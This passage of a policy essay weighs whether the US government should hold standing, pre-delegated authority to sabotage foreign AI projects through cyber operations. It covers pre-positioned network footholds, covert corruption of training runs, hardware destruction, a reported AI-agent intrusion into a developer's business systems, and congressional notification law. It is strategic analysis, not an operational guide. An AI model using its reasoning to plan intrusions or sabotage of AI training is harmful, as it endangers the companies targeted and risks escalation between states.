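A government that wants to be able to act within weeks therefore has to break into AI projects long before it has any reason to disrupt them. PPD-20's target planning was an early step in this direction in 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, from chips and data centres to finished models. The published text does not mention disruption, but access gained for spying could also be used for sabotage.

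To get into companies' networks early, a government must decide early which companies to target. A unit choosing a year before DeepSeek's model surprised American officials might have picked the wrong company. The government also needs separate access to each project it wants to be able to stop, and Cyber Command is already short of teams.

A standing authority to disrupt AI projects would be of little use unless someone had also approved the necessary intrusions months earlier. In Canada and Britain, foreign spying generally needs an independent official's approval, but operations that only disrupt do not, so gaining access could face a stricter independent check than the attack itself.

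A unit can also lose its access while waiting to use it. Suppose the victim has a 5% chance of discovering a foothold each month (an invented figure). The chance that it stays hidden is 54% after one year and 29% after two. A second, independent foothold would raise the chance of having at least one left after a year from 54% to 79%, but it would also raise the chance that the victim had found at least one from 46% to 71%. In practice the footholds would not be independent, because a company that finds one intruder will look for others.

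Undiscovered footholds can also fail when companies update software or replace equipment. Neslony calls footholds "fragile, slow to weaponize, and often unusable" when a mission requires them. Bahrami and colleagues quote a Defense Science Board task force, which warned the Pentagon in 2017 that cyber weapons, unlike guided bombs, cannot be stored "with confidence that they will work when needed".

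A government that broke into an AI company's network early, to keep the option of acting later, could be discovered, lose its access and face a better-protected rival before any emergency arose. Ukrainian energy companies found Sandworm's intrusion months before the 2015 power cut but did nothing about it, so the attack succeeded mainly through luck. An AI company that had been warned about sabotage would be more likely to remove the intruder, fix the weakness and cut its most important systems off from other networks.

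### How long would the project stay disrupted?

AI companies already prepare for failed training runs because equipment often breaks on its own. They periodically save copies of the partly trained model so they can resume from the latest one after a crash. If a company saved a copy every day, an attack that openly crashed the run would set the company back by up to a day of training, plus the time needed for repairs.

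Hidden sabotage could do more harm. If an attack secretly spoils the training and nobody notices for 30 days, the company has to return to a copy of the model saved before the attack. It loses 30 days of training plus the time it takes to find the fault. But most of that delay builds up only while the sabotage is running. To delay a project by two months, an attacker would have to start nearly two months before the project was due to finish and stay unnoticed throughout, so hidden sabotage is poorly suited to an emergency.

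Fear might lengthen the delay. A company that found one corrupted run might not trust its older copies, its software or its own staff, and might stop work to check everything. Albright and colleagues write in their update that Stuxnet "rattled the Iranians", and Iran shut down many centrifuges as a precaution. Planners would find this effect hard to rely on, because it depends on how frightened the victim is. A company that believed it was weeks from a breakthrough might accept the risk and carry on.

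Wrecking equipment would halt a project for longer than corrupting data, particularly if the owner could not easily buy more chips. Iran was in a similar position when Stuxnet struck, because sanctions stopped it from buying nuclear equipment abroad. But physical damage comes closest to a use of force, so under the reported terms of NSPM-13 the president would probably have to approve it.

Even then, the company might be able to train elsewhere. A large AI company normally runs many computers to serve its customers and could switch some of them to training. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies might spread training across several sites, or develop better algorithms, which don't depend on a particular building. Sites that share training have to exchange large amounts of data, and a company that takes computers away from serving customers loses income. A government-backed project in a race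 would probably accept both drawbacks.

Cutting the project's network off from the internet would make it harder to attack, but Stuxnet did reach a plant with no internet connection after long preparation. An attacker already inside the network might also lose remote access. Isolation would slow the developers too, by making outside software and cloud services harder to use, so a company might not accept it until it faced a serious threat. A government that openly threatened sabotage would give the company a reason to isolate its network sooner.

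*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a failure of this kind. The president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI project after China steals an American model. By then China has moved much of its computing power into a single zone, isolated it from outside networks and divided it internally, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. The scenario illustrates how a project could protect itself before anyone ordered an attack, but it is not evidence, because the authors chose the outcome.

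Sabotage is weakest against models that already exist. A finished model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in many places. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, as Chinese companies often do, no cyber operation can take it back, and an attacker can only delay the company's next model.

A state that is behind may do better to use the same access for theft. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could stay competitive by stealing an American model, even if its own industry could not keep up. A stolen model narrows the gap as soon as the thief can run it, and the owner may never discover the theft. But theft does not help a government that fears its rival will lose control of its AI, because the dangerous project continues and a second copy now exists.

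### Is the delay longer than the lead?

How much a delay matters depends on the lead it is meant to reduce. By available estimates, American and Chinese models are months apart. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months.

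Both estimates compare publicly available models. The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too, so the true gap could be months longer or shorter than estimated, and that uncertainty exceeds the length of most recorded disruptions.

On these figures China is behind, so an American operation today would extend an American lead, but a standing authority is meant for a future in which China is ahead. In the earlier illustration, a three-month lead was equal to thirty months of research at the old pace. If China had that lead and sabotage delayed it by two weeks, it would still be two and a half months ahead, equal to twenty-five months of research at the old pace. The delay would remove only about a sixth of the lead, however fast AI research became.

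A delay would have to last about three months to remove a three-month lead. The Ukrainian power cuts lasted hours. Among Cyber Command's known peacetime operations, the one against a Revolutionary Guards database had the longest effect, at more than two months, but the Guards were not known for managing their data carefully. Six or seven two-week delays would also add up to three months, but the company would learn from each attack, as the operators in Kyiv did.

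A short interruption could still be useful if the two sides were only weeks apart, or if diplomats were close to an agreement and needed time to finish it. It might also help if a project was about to deploy a dangerous model and the attacker expected the project's own government to intervene once it understood the risk. In these cases the attacker would know what it hoped would happen during the delay. Without such a plan, the operation would probably delay the rival only slightly and make it much angrier.

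### What AI changes

AI can shorten the slowest stage. Neslony expects AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to take over much of the work of exploring a network, checking access and choosing tools.

An incident in October 2026 suggests that the early steps of such an operation can already take less than a day. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents got into the business systems of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. The agents entered through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached source code, conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained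 model), and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

The incident is good evidence that an attacker no longer needs months to enter an AI company's outer systems. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because the agents did not reach the models. A real attacker could have used the internal messages to plan the next step, but how long that step would have taken is unknown. Arnold also thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones.

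The American military is only starting to use AI for this work. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. The budget documents stress processing large amounts of data, spotting malicious activity and responding faster than people can, which sounds more like defence than attack. An official at the command described its many separate projects as "home brew".

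The Army's plans are mainly defensive as well. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes an Army Cyber Command task force of about a dozen people, set up in April, that has planned a network protection team made up entirely of AI agents. The agents train in an isolated test system before they work on the Army's network, and people check what they do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said none had yet "strayed" and his staff would loosen the limits gradually as the agents learned. Secret programmes may be further ahead, but public information does not suggest a force that could break into a defended Chinese laboratory in days.

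AI speeds up repair too. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing how fast an attacker can strike with how fast the victim can recover. They argue that if AI let an attacker cause new damage before the victim had repaired the old, temporary effects could become permanent in practice. This is a forecast, and some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security products, but the comparison is useful. Suppose an attacker succeeds every ten days and each repair takes five, so the project is down half the time. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, attacks succeed every five days and repairs take two and a half, so the project is still down half the time. The attacker gains only if AI speeds up attacks more than repairs.

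An AI company is better placed than almost any other victim to keep up with attackers, because it has its own advanced models and people who know how to use them. In July 2025, experts at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) expected AI to help defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers could exploit them. They were less confident about defending against AI that deceives employees, for example by imitating a colleague. They also thought that many AI companies protected their models no better than a university or a startup would. The recent advances in AI agents came well after the meeting, so the experts' judgement that attackers had gained only modestly from AI is out of date. The weak security they described still matters, and governments have begun to work on it.

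In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect America's most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage practice attacks and improve data-centre security. China could give its own companies similar help, and its close ties with them would make that easier. If it did, an American unit that gained a foothold in their networks this year might lose it before the emergency it was meant for.

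AI could nevertheless strengthen the case for delegation. If it cut the time needed for access from 270 days to 30 in the earlier example, the response would take 72 days with ordinary approval and 44 with delegated approval. Delegation would then save more than a third of the time instead of 9%. A unit that could break in faster would depend less on old footholds, and debate in Washington would account for more of the delay. But the response would still take more than six weeks, and a project with clean copies and its own AI to help with repairs might recover in only a few days.

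## What does approval in advance cost in oversight, and what limits could reduce the cost?

In the hypothetical timetable for an operation against an AI project, delegated approval saved 28 days. Diplomats, intelligence officers and White House staff would have spent those days reviewing the plan, and one of them might have found a good reason to change or cancel it. How much this loss of oversight matters depends on how often their objections would have been right and whether anyone else would catch the same mistakes in time.

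### What each check does, and when

Other agencies can spot problems that military planners are badly placed to see, such as an agreement that an ambassador is about to sign with the country hosting the target server. Under PPD-20, these agencies had something close to a veto. Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff complained in 2018 that "anyone could stop the process at any point".

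Gary Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer, quotes that remark in an essay defending the change, *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* (2021). Corn explains that under NSPM-13, the official who receives the power also runs the coordination, which used to be the National Security Council's job. Other agencies can still object, but their objections go to the department that wants to act. Lin cites a Washington Post report that, before the 2022 revision, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing.

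Legal review inside the Pentagon also comes before an operation, and delegation weakens it less. Ney lists questions that lawyers ask, including what the target system is for and whether the operation will affect civilians or public services. They also check that the operation stays within the president's specific authorisations and NSPM-13. This review should catch unlawful operations, but it may not catch lawful ones that are foolish. It also gets weaker as the approval gets broader, because almost any plan fits a vague description.

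Congress mostly learns of operations after they happen. Chesney argues that late notice is still useful because it lets legislators change the law and makes officials more careful, since they know somebody outside their own circle will find out. The effect on officials begins before the operation, provided they care what the committees think.

Public debate is the last form of oversight to take effect, if it happens at all. The public learned the terms of PPD-20 from a leak and has never seen those of NSPM-13. Debate can correct a policy over several years but can't stop an operation the public doesn't know about.

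The 2018 law that exempted secret military cyber operations from the covert action rules also let the defense secretary approve them without the president's signature. Chesney thinks the secretary's approval still has some value, but that the White House has less reason to vet a plan when the president doesn't have to sign it.

### What the government must tell Congress

Congress exempted military cyber operations from the covert action rules and wrote separate notification rules for them. The main ones are in Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code and in the notes to section 394 of that title. The "defense committees" in the table are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

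| Rule | What Congress learns | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1642 of the 2020 defense act | Powers over cyber operations that the president delegates to the defense secretary | 15 days after the delegation | Armed services committees |
| Section 1642 of the 2020 defense act | Each concept of operations that the secretary approves under those powers | 15 days after approval | Armed services committees |
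| 10 U.S.C. 395 | Each "sensitive military cyber operation" | 48 hours after the operation | Defense committees |
| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Each use of a legally approved cyber weapon | 48 hours after use | Defense committees |
| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter | Defense committees |
| Quarterly briefing | Military cyber operations in the previous quarter | Every quarter | Defense committees |
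| Section 1644 of the 2020 defense act | All named cyber operations in the previous calendar year | 1 March | Defense committees |
| Covert action law, for comparison | The president's finding | Before the action starts, with exceptions | Intelligence committees |

For an operation to be "sensitive" under section 395, the armed forces must carry it out and intend an effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry at least a medium risk on one of several measures, including harm to other systems, political retaliation and unwanted detection, although the secretary can treat an operation as sensitive when its risks are low. The section exempts covert action, which has its own rules, and training exercises to which every affected country has consented. The U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for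 Sensitive Military Cyber Operations* shows the same text in force in April 2026.

Section 396 has the same two exemptions but applies regardless of the risk or the target. It covers any case in which the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if one of its departments has approved that capability under international law. Under both sections, the secretary must tell the committees 14 days before changing the notification procedures, but does not have to tell them before an attack.

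The exception is section 1642 of the 2020 act, which is separate from the 2019 provision of the same number on responding to campaigns of cyberattacks. It requires that the armed services committees receive a description of a plan, with its objectives and the countries concerned, within 15 days of the secretary's approval. If the secretary approves a plan on 1 June for disrupting Chinese AI projects, the committees must have the description by 16 June. Congress may hear nothing until after the damage if Cyber Command strikes on 3 June, but the committees will have known about the plan for months if it strikes in October.

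A standing approval is better for oversight than a sudden decision in one way. When the president personally orders a single operation, nobody has delegated authority, so section 1642 does not apply and Congress learns of it only afterwards. A plan approved well ahead gives legislators time to ask questions, as long as it is specific enough for them to know what to ask.

Nobody outside government knows how well these rules work. Chesney wrote in 2020 that finding out would take extensive interviews with the people who apply them, and the public record since then contains little evidence on the question.

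### Gaps that an AI company could fall through

Read literally, section 395 might not cover sabotage of a private AI company, because the target has to be a terrorist organisation or "a country", which includes its armed forces and proxy forces. A state laboratory would qualify, and a company working closely with its government probably would too. A company without such ties might not, even if it worried US officials. The secretary's discretion would not bring that company under the section, because it replaces only the condition about risk. Section 396 would still require notice within 48 hours if the tool counted as a weapon. Otherwise, the committees would learn of the sabotage at the next quarterly briefing.

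The risk test is weak because its rating for political retaliation comes from an assessment in the operation's own plan, which gives the people who want to act a large part in deciding whether Congress is notified quickly. An operation that planners expect to stay hidden will tend to score low for detection, and perhaps for retaliation too, since a victim that suspects nothing has no reason to retaliate. Prompt notice to Congress could therefore be less likely when planners hope a company will blame a software fault.

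The deadline for notifying Congress is also unclear for slow sabotage. Notice is due within 48 hours "following such operation", which could mean after the operation ends. If Cyber Command corrupted a training run for 30 days, Congress might not learn of it until the second month. The Pentagon's notification procedures may settle this point, but they are not public.

Footholds are even harder to classify. Section 395 applies to operations intended to cause an effect, so gaining a foothold for possible later use would probably not trigger it. Ali, a Marine Corps lawyer, argued in *The Bloody Nose* (2019) that the section would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for an attack by troops. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a covered operation, but it still depends on the intended effect. The committees should learn about military footholds from the quarterly briefing,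 since U.S. Code section 394 counts "associated preparatory actions" as part of a secret operation.

If officials class the foothold as spying, they should tell the intelligence committees instead, which are legally entitled to know about significant activities that agencies are still planning. Chesney notes that this gives the military a reason to avoid the intelligence label. With reports split between committees, one group of legislators might know that the United States is inside a Chinese laboratory's network while another knows that the secretary has approved a plan to disrupt it.

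### Seventeen months without the rules

Congress had to press for access to the text of NSPM-13. In February 2019 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee wrote to President Trump asking for a copy. MeriTalk lists the letter's signatories as Democrats Adam Smith and Jim Langevin and Republicans Mac Thornberry and Elise Stefanik.

By July the committees still had not seen the memorandum. Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019) reported that Cyber Command had meanwhile carried out at least three publicly known operations, two against Russia and one against Iran. Section 395 already entitled the committees to notices about sensitive operations, but without the memorandum they could not judge whether an operation had followed the president's rules. Langevin's office said the refusal to share it made it harder for Congress to ensure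 that the military was following "both law and policy".

Langevin told Roll Call that he could not recall the executive branch withholding such a significant document before. Thornberry, the committee's senior Republican, made a similar complaint in remarks quoted by C4ISRNET (2020). He said that the Obama administration had shared its rules, but the Trump administration had changed them and then been reluctant to show them. The committee had to go to the White House counsel, who agreed to follow the earlier precedent.

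Congress was not satisfied with that promise, so it put a requirement in the defence act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019, giving the White House 30 days to hand over the documents. House members read them in March 2020, several weeks after the deadline. Langevin put the total wait at more than 17 months. Members of the Senate committee could also read the memorandum.

After reading NSPM-13, Langevin said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". This is probably the best outside evidence that the memorandum contains real limits, because Langevin belonged to the opposition party, had spent a year criticising the White House and had reason to report a problem. However, he was judging only the written rules. He also asked for measures of success that went beyond counting operations, which suggests that Congress did not yet have good ones. His assessment would not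 cover any changes another president made to the memorandum.

The episode also shows the limits of notification as a check. Leaders of both parties on the responsible committee agreed that they should see the memorandum and had a precedent to cite, but getting it still took a new law and more than a year. Section 1642, passed in the same act, should make a repeat harder because it requires that the committees be notified of a new delegation within 15 days. But the notice only has to describe the powers, not include the text of the memorandum.

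### The arguments over delegation

Corn's case for delegation starts from the premise that failing to decide is itself a decision. An official who waits may be choosing to let an attack continue, and should have to justify that as carefully as a choice to act. Corn objects that under PPD-20 an agency could block a plan by never finishing its review, without having to answer for the result, though he does not claim that acting is always right. He calls this "a design flaw, not a feature". The congressional negotiators on the 2018 law also criticized the process, writing that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations" over whether such operations were covert action.

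He is right about accountability, but delegation is only one remedy. The White House could also have set a deadline for objections and required a named official to sign each one. An agency that missed the deadline could no longer object, and the president would settle any remaining disputes. PPD-20 had no deadline for a decision, so nobody knows whether the old process would have worked with one.

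Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King warned in a 2022 letter to President Biden, which WisPolitics published, that weakening NSPM-13 would signal to adversaries "a lack of credible willingness" to use cyber weapons. This is hard to assess because adversaries cannot read the memorandum. They can see the operations, and a president who wants to show willingness can approve more of them.

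A month later Gallagher narrowed the complaint. In a statement published by WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), he objected to adding interagency input "in the midst of the execution phase" and asked whether anyone could believe that "more speed bumps help". Critics could accept much of this, because a plan can be reviewed thoroughly months ahead and the unit still left alone once the operation has started.

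The State Department's supporters answered that avoiding diplomatic damage and bad precedents was worth any lost speed. The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS*, a mock briefing for the president, supported giving Cyber Command more freedom, but only with conditions. Without them, it warned, the Pentagon might "drag you into more unwanted fights".

Supporters of the delegation also said from the start that it was limited. Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018) reported Grynkewich's assurance that the military would receive only select, prescribed powers and that civilian oversight would continue. Lin quotes a member of the Joint Staff who said that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level". Lin has heard the same from people involved and believes it, but finds it "not particularly reassuring" while the list stays secret.

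Only some of these claims can be checked against the public record. It supports the claim that operations increased after 2018. Some experts told DefenseScoop (2025) that a lack of clear authority had been the main obstacle before then, and Corn cites General Nakasone's acknowledgement of dozens of operations since. But Langevin found the number of operations to be an inadequate measure.

The claim that quicker action would deter adversaries looks weaker. Corn argues that the old restraint encouraged them, then gives three examples of the country's continued insecurity: the breach of the software company SolarWinds, the Microsoft Exchange hack and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. All three came to light after NSPM-13 had been in force for at least two years, so they are poor evidence that delegation deterred anyone. They do not show that it failed either, since there might have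 been more such attacks without it, and Corn says that no single cause explains the country's insecurity.

No publicly known operation under the delegation has led to what critics feared most, which was a war involving the United States or an open break with an ally. Smaller harms, such as a lost source or a private protest from the French government, would normally stay secret. Corn himself concedes that it is difficult to judge whether NSPM-13 balances speed and coordination properly as long as it remains classified.

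Mark Montgomery, who worked on the 2018 law as a Senate aide, told CyberScoop that if the White House gave the State Department too large a role, nobody would know "until we fail to execute an operation in a smooth and effective manner". Likewise, if the delegation goes too far, nobody outside will know until an operation goes badly wrong. A government can tolerate finding out that way when the targets are criminals' servers.

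### Why an AI project is different

The best argument for delegation assumes that there are many decisions to make. Suppose a military unit takes down 100 servers in a year and is wrong about five. If each mistake can be settled with an apology and some compensation, sending every case to the president would waste time. But a government might decide only once to sabotage the leading AI project of a nuclear-armed state, and a mistake could start a war.

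Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents compared with how much its delay causes. High stakes alone don't settle this, because supporters of a standing authority can reply that acting too late would also be a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quick review by the president has a one in ten chance of preventing a mistaken attack and a one in a hundred chance of making a justified attack come too late. The review is then worthwhile unless missing the opportunity would be more than ten times as bad as the mistaken attack. If the review took six weeks, with the same chance of preventing a mistake but an even chance of making a justified attack come too late, it would be worthwhile only if the mistaken attack were more than five times as bad as the missed opportunity.

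So the length of the review matters much more than whether there is one. This also limits how far Corn's reasoning extends to AI projects. His strongest examples are drone swarms and self-directing malware, which arrive faster than people can think, and he is surely right that the White House cannot manage each response to them. But a training run lasts weeks or months. Even if AI research sped up greatly, there would usually be time for one person to make a decision.

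The evidence would also be weaker than when investigators have traced an attack on a hospital to a gang's server, because a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Under a delegation, fewer people outside the Pentagon would have standing to challenge that evidence.

Notifying Congress after an operation would be almost useless, because its strongest power is its control of funding. Ali gives the example of Angola, where Congress banned covert American activities in 1976. That power can stop a programme that continues for years, but it cannot reverse an operation that ended two days before the notice arrived. The company's engineers might notice the failed training run within hours, so the Chinese government could know about the attack before Congress did.

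The War Powers Resolution would not add much oversight either. It requires the president to notify Congress when American forces enter hostilities, but Chesney concludes that a cyber operation alone would not trigger that duty. A cyber operation that might lead to war with China could therefore begin with no more notice to Congress than an attack on a database.

### Six limits on a standing authority

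A government that still wanted to prepare for such an operation could put limits on the authority. The delays in the table are rough estimates that assume officials have practised the procedure.

| Limit | Delay when officials want to act | Mistake it would catch | Existing arrangement it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve planning and access in advance, but reserve effects for the president | Hours to a few days, possibly none in total | Attacking on weak evidence or at a bad political moment | PPD-20's target plans |
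| Name the triggers | None once written | Attacking an ordinary competitor | The 2019 act's test for a campaign of cyberattacks |
| Set an expiry date | None, unless the authority has just lapsed | Relying on outdated targets and assumptions | Canada's one-year and Britain's six-month authorisations |
| Require a second agency's consent | Hours to days, with a deadline | Diplomatic damage or lost intelligence | Canada's "two-key" system |
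| Brief a few legislators beforehand | Hours | An operation that officials could not defend to outsiders | Covert action findings |
| Require independent review | Days if beforehand, none if afterwards | Misread evidence, biased risk ratings or an approval that is too broad | Japan's commission; Canadian and British watchdogs |

**Reserving effects for the president** offers the most protection for the least delay. In the invented timetable, a unit that already had access needed 14 days: five for intelligence work, two for delegated approval and seven to prepare its tools. If standing approval covered the preparation, the unit could begin it as soon as the intelligence was ready, and the president would have those seven days to decide. The operation would then take 12 days, two fewer than under full delegation.

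This arrangement fits Lin's principle of reserving strategically significant operations for the president. Lin's example is any operation that might affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons, and an attack on a leading AI project could belong in the same category. But gaining access also carries risks, and a president who approves intrusions into ten laboratories with one signature may not have thought hard about any of them. The plan should therefore list each target by name, along with what would happen if its owner discovered the intrusion.

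**Triggers** would keep officials from using the authority against projects that are merely successful. An AI trigger could be modeled on the 2019 act, which first requires establishing that a campaign of cyberattacks is under way. It might require evidence from at least two independent sources that a project had automated most of its research, and a finding that diplomacy had failed or could not work in time.

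Any such wording would have the usual weaknesses of a red line, but they matter less if meeting the trigger only allows officials to ask the president for a decision. A vague trigger would then do far less harm than if it authorized an attack, and the president could still act on a danger the drafters had not foreseen.

**An expiry date** forces officials to review the authority. By then the leading project may have changed, diplomats may have opened talks, or the target may have closed the foothold. Because AI models improve within months, even Britain's six-month limit could be too long, and three months might be more sensible. Renewal should take some effort, as it does in Canada, so that nobody signs out of habit. The order should also include a plan for the footholds once the authority lapses, since keeping them without an approved purpose brings risk and no benefit.

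**A second agency's consent** would restore some of the review that delegation removed. The State Department is the obvious candidate because it would consider the third country whose data centre is involved. The director of national intelligence might be a better choice if the main worry is the evidence. According to Lawfare, in the American programme against foreign criminals, the attorney general and the homeland security secretary each choose one of the two directors who coordinate on approvals, so neither department controls both posts. But coordination is weaker than consent, and so is the "documented dispute resolution process" in the 2022 revision of NSPM-13.

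Corn's objection to unaccountable vetoes applies fully here. The second agency should have perhaps 24 hours to answer, a named official should sign any refusal and give reasons, and the president should be able to overrule the refusal. Requiring a second agency's consent need not be slow, since Canada's foreign minister can consent by telephone.

**Briefing a few legislators** would copy the covert action rules, under which the president's finding normally goes to Congress before the action starts. In sensitive cases, presidents tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. For a military operation, the leaders of the armed services committees would have to join them. The briefing matters more if the president keeps the final decision, because section 1642 of the 2020 act requires notice only of powers the president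 has delegated.

The legislators could not veto anything, and secrecy would stop them from consulting colleagues or experts. But they could tell the president directly that the case was weak, and an official who expects that meeting will prepare for it. The promise to inform them would need to be law. Ali says the first President Bush promised not to delay notice of covert actions "beyond a few days", which people in Congress took to mean 48 hours, but that understanding does not bind later presidents.

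**Independent review** could catch errors that the other limits might miss. The president, the second agency and the legislators would probably all read the same intelligence assessment, so a mistake in it could mislead all of them. A reviewer with access to the raw evidence and no stake in the operation might notice that the "automated laboratory" was an ordinary cloud computing centre.

Japan gives its oversight commission the power to refuse, except in urgent cases. An American law that let an outside panel forbid a military operation would probably face a constitutional challenge, because the president commands the armed forces. A small standing team could instead have the right to see everything and argue against the attack before the president decides. This would avoid most of that difficulty, and the team could work while the unit was preparing. Review afterwards is easier to arrange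 and adds no delay, but it would come too late to affect the operation itself. Still, Canada's watchdog found its ministers' approvals too vague within the first few years, and an American reviewer could check a standing authority for the same fault before anyone had used it.
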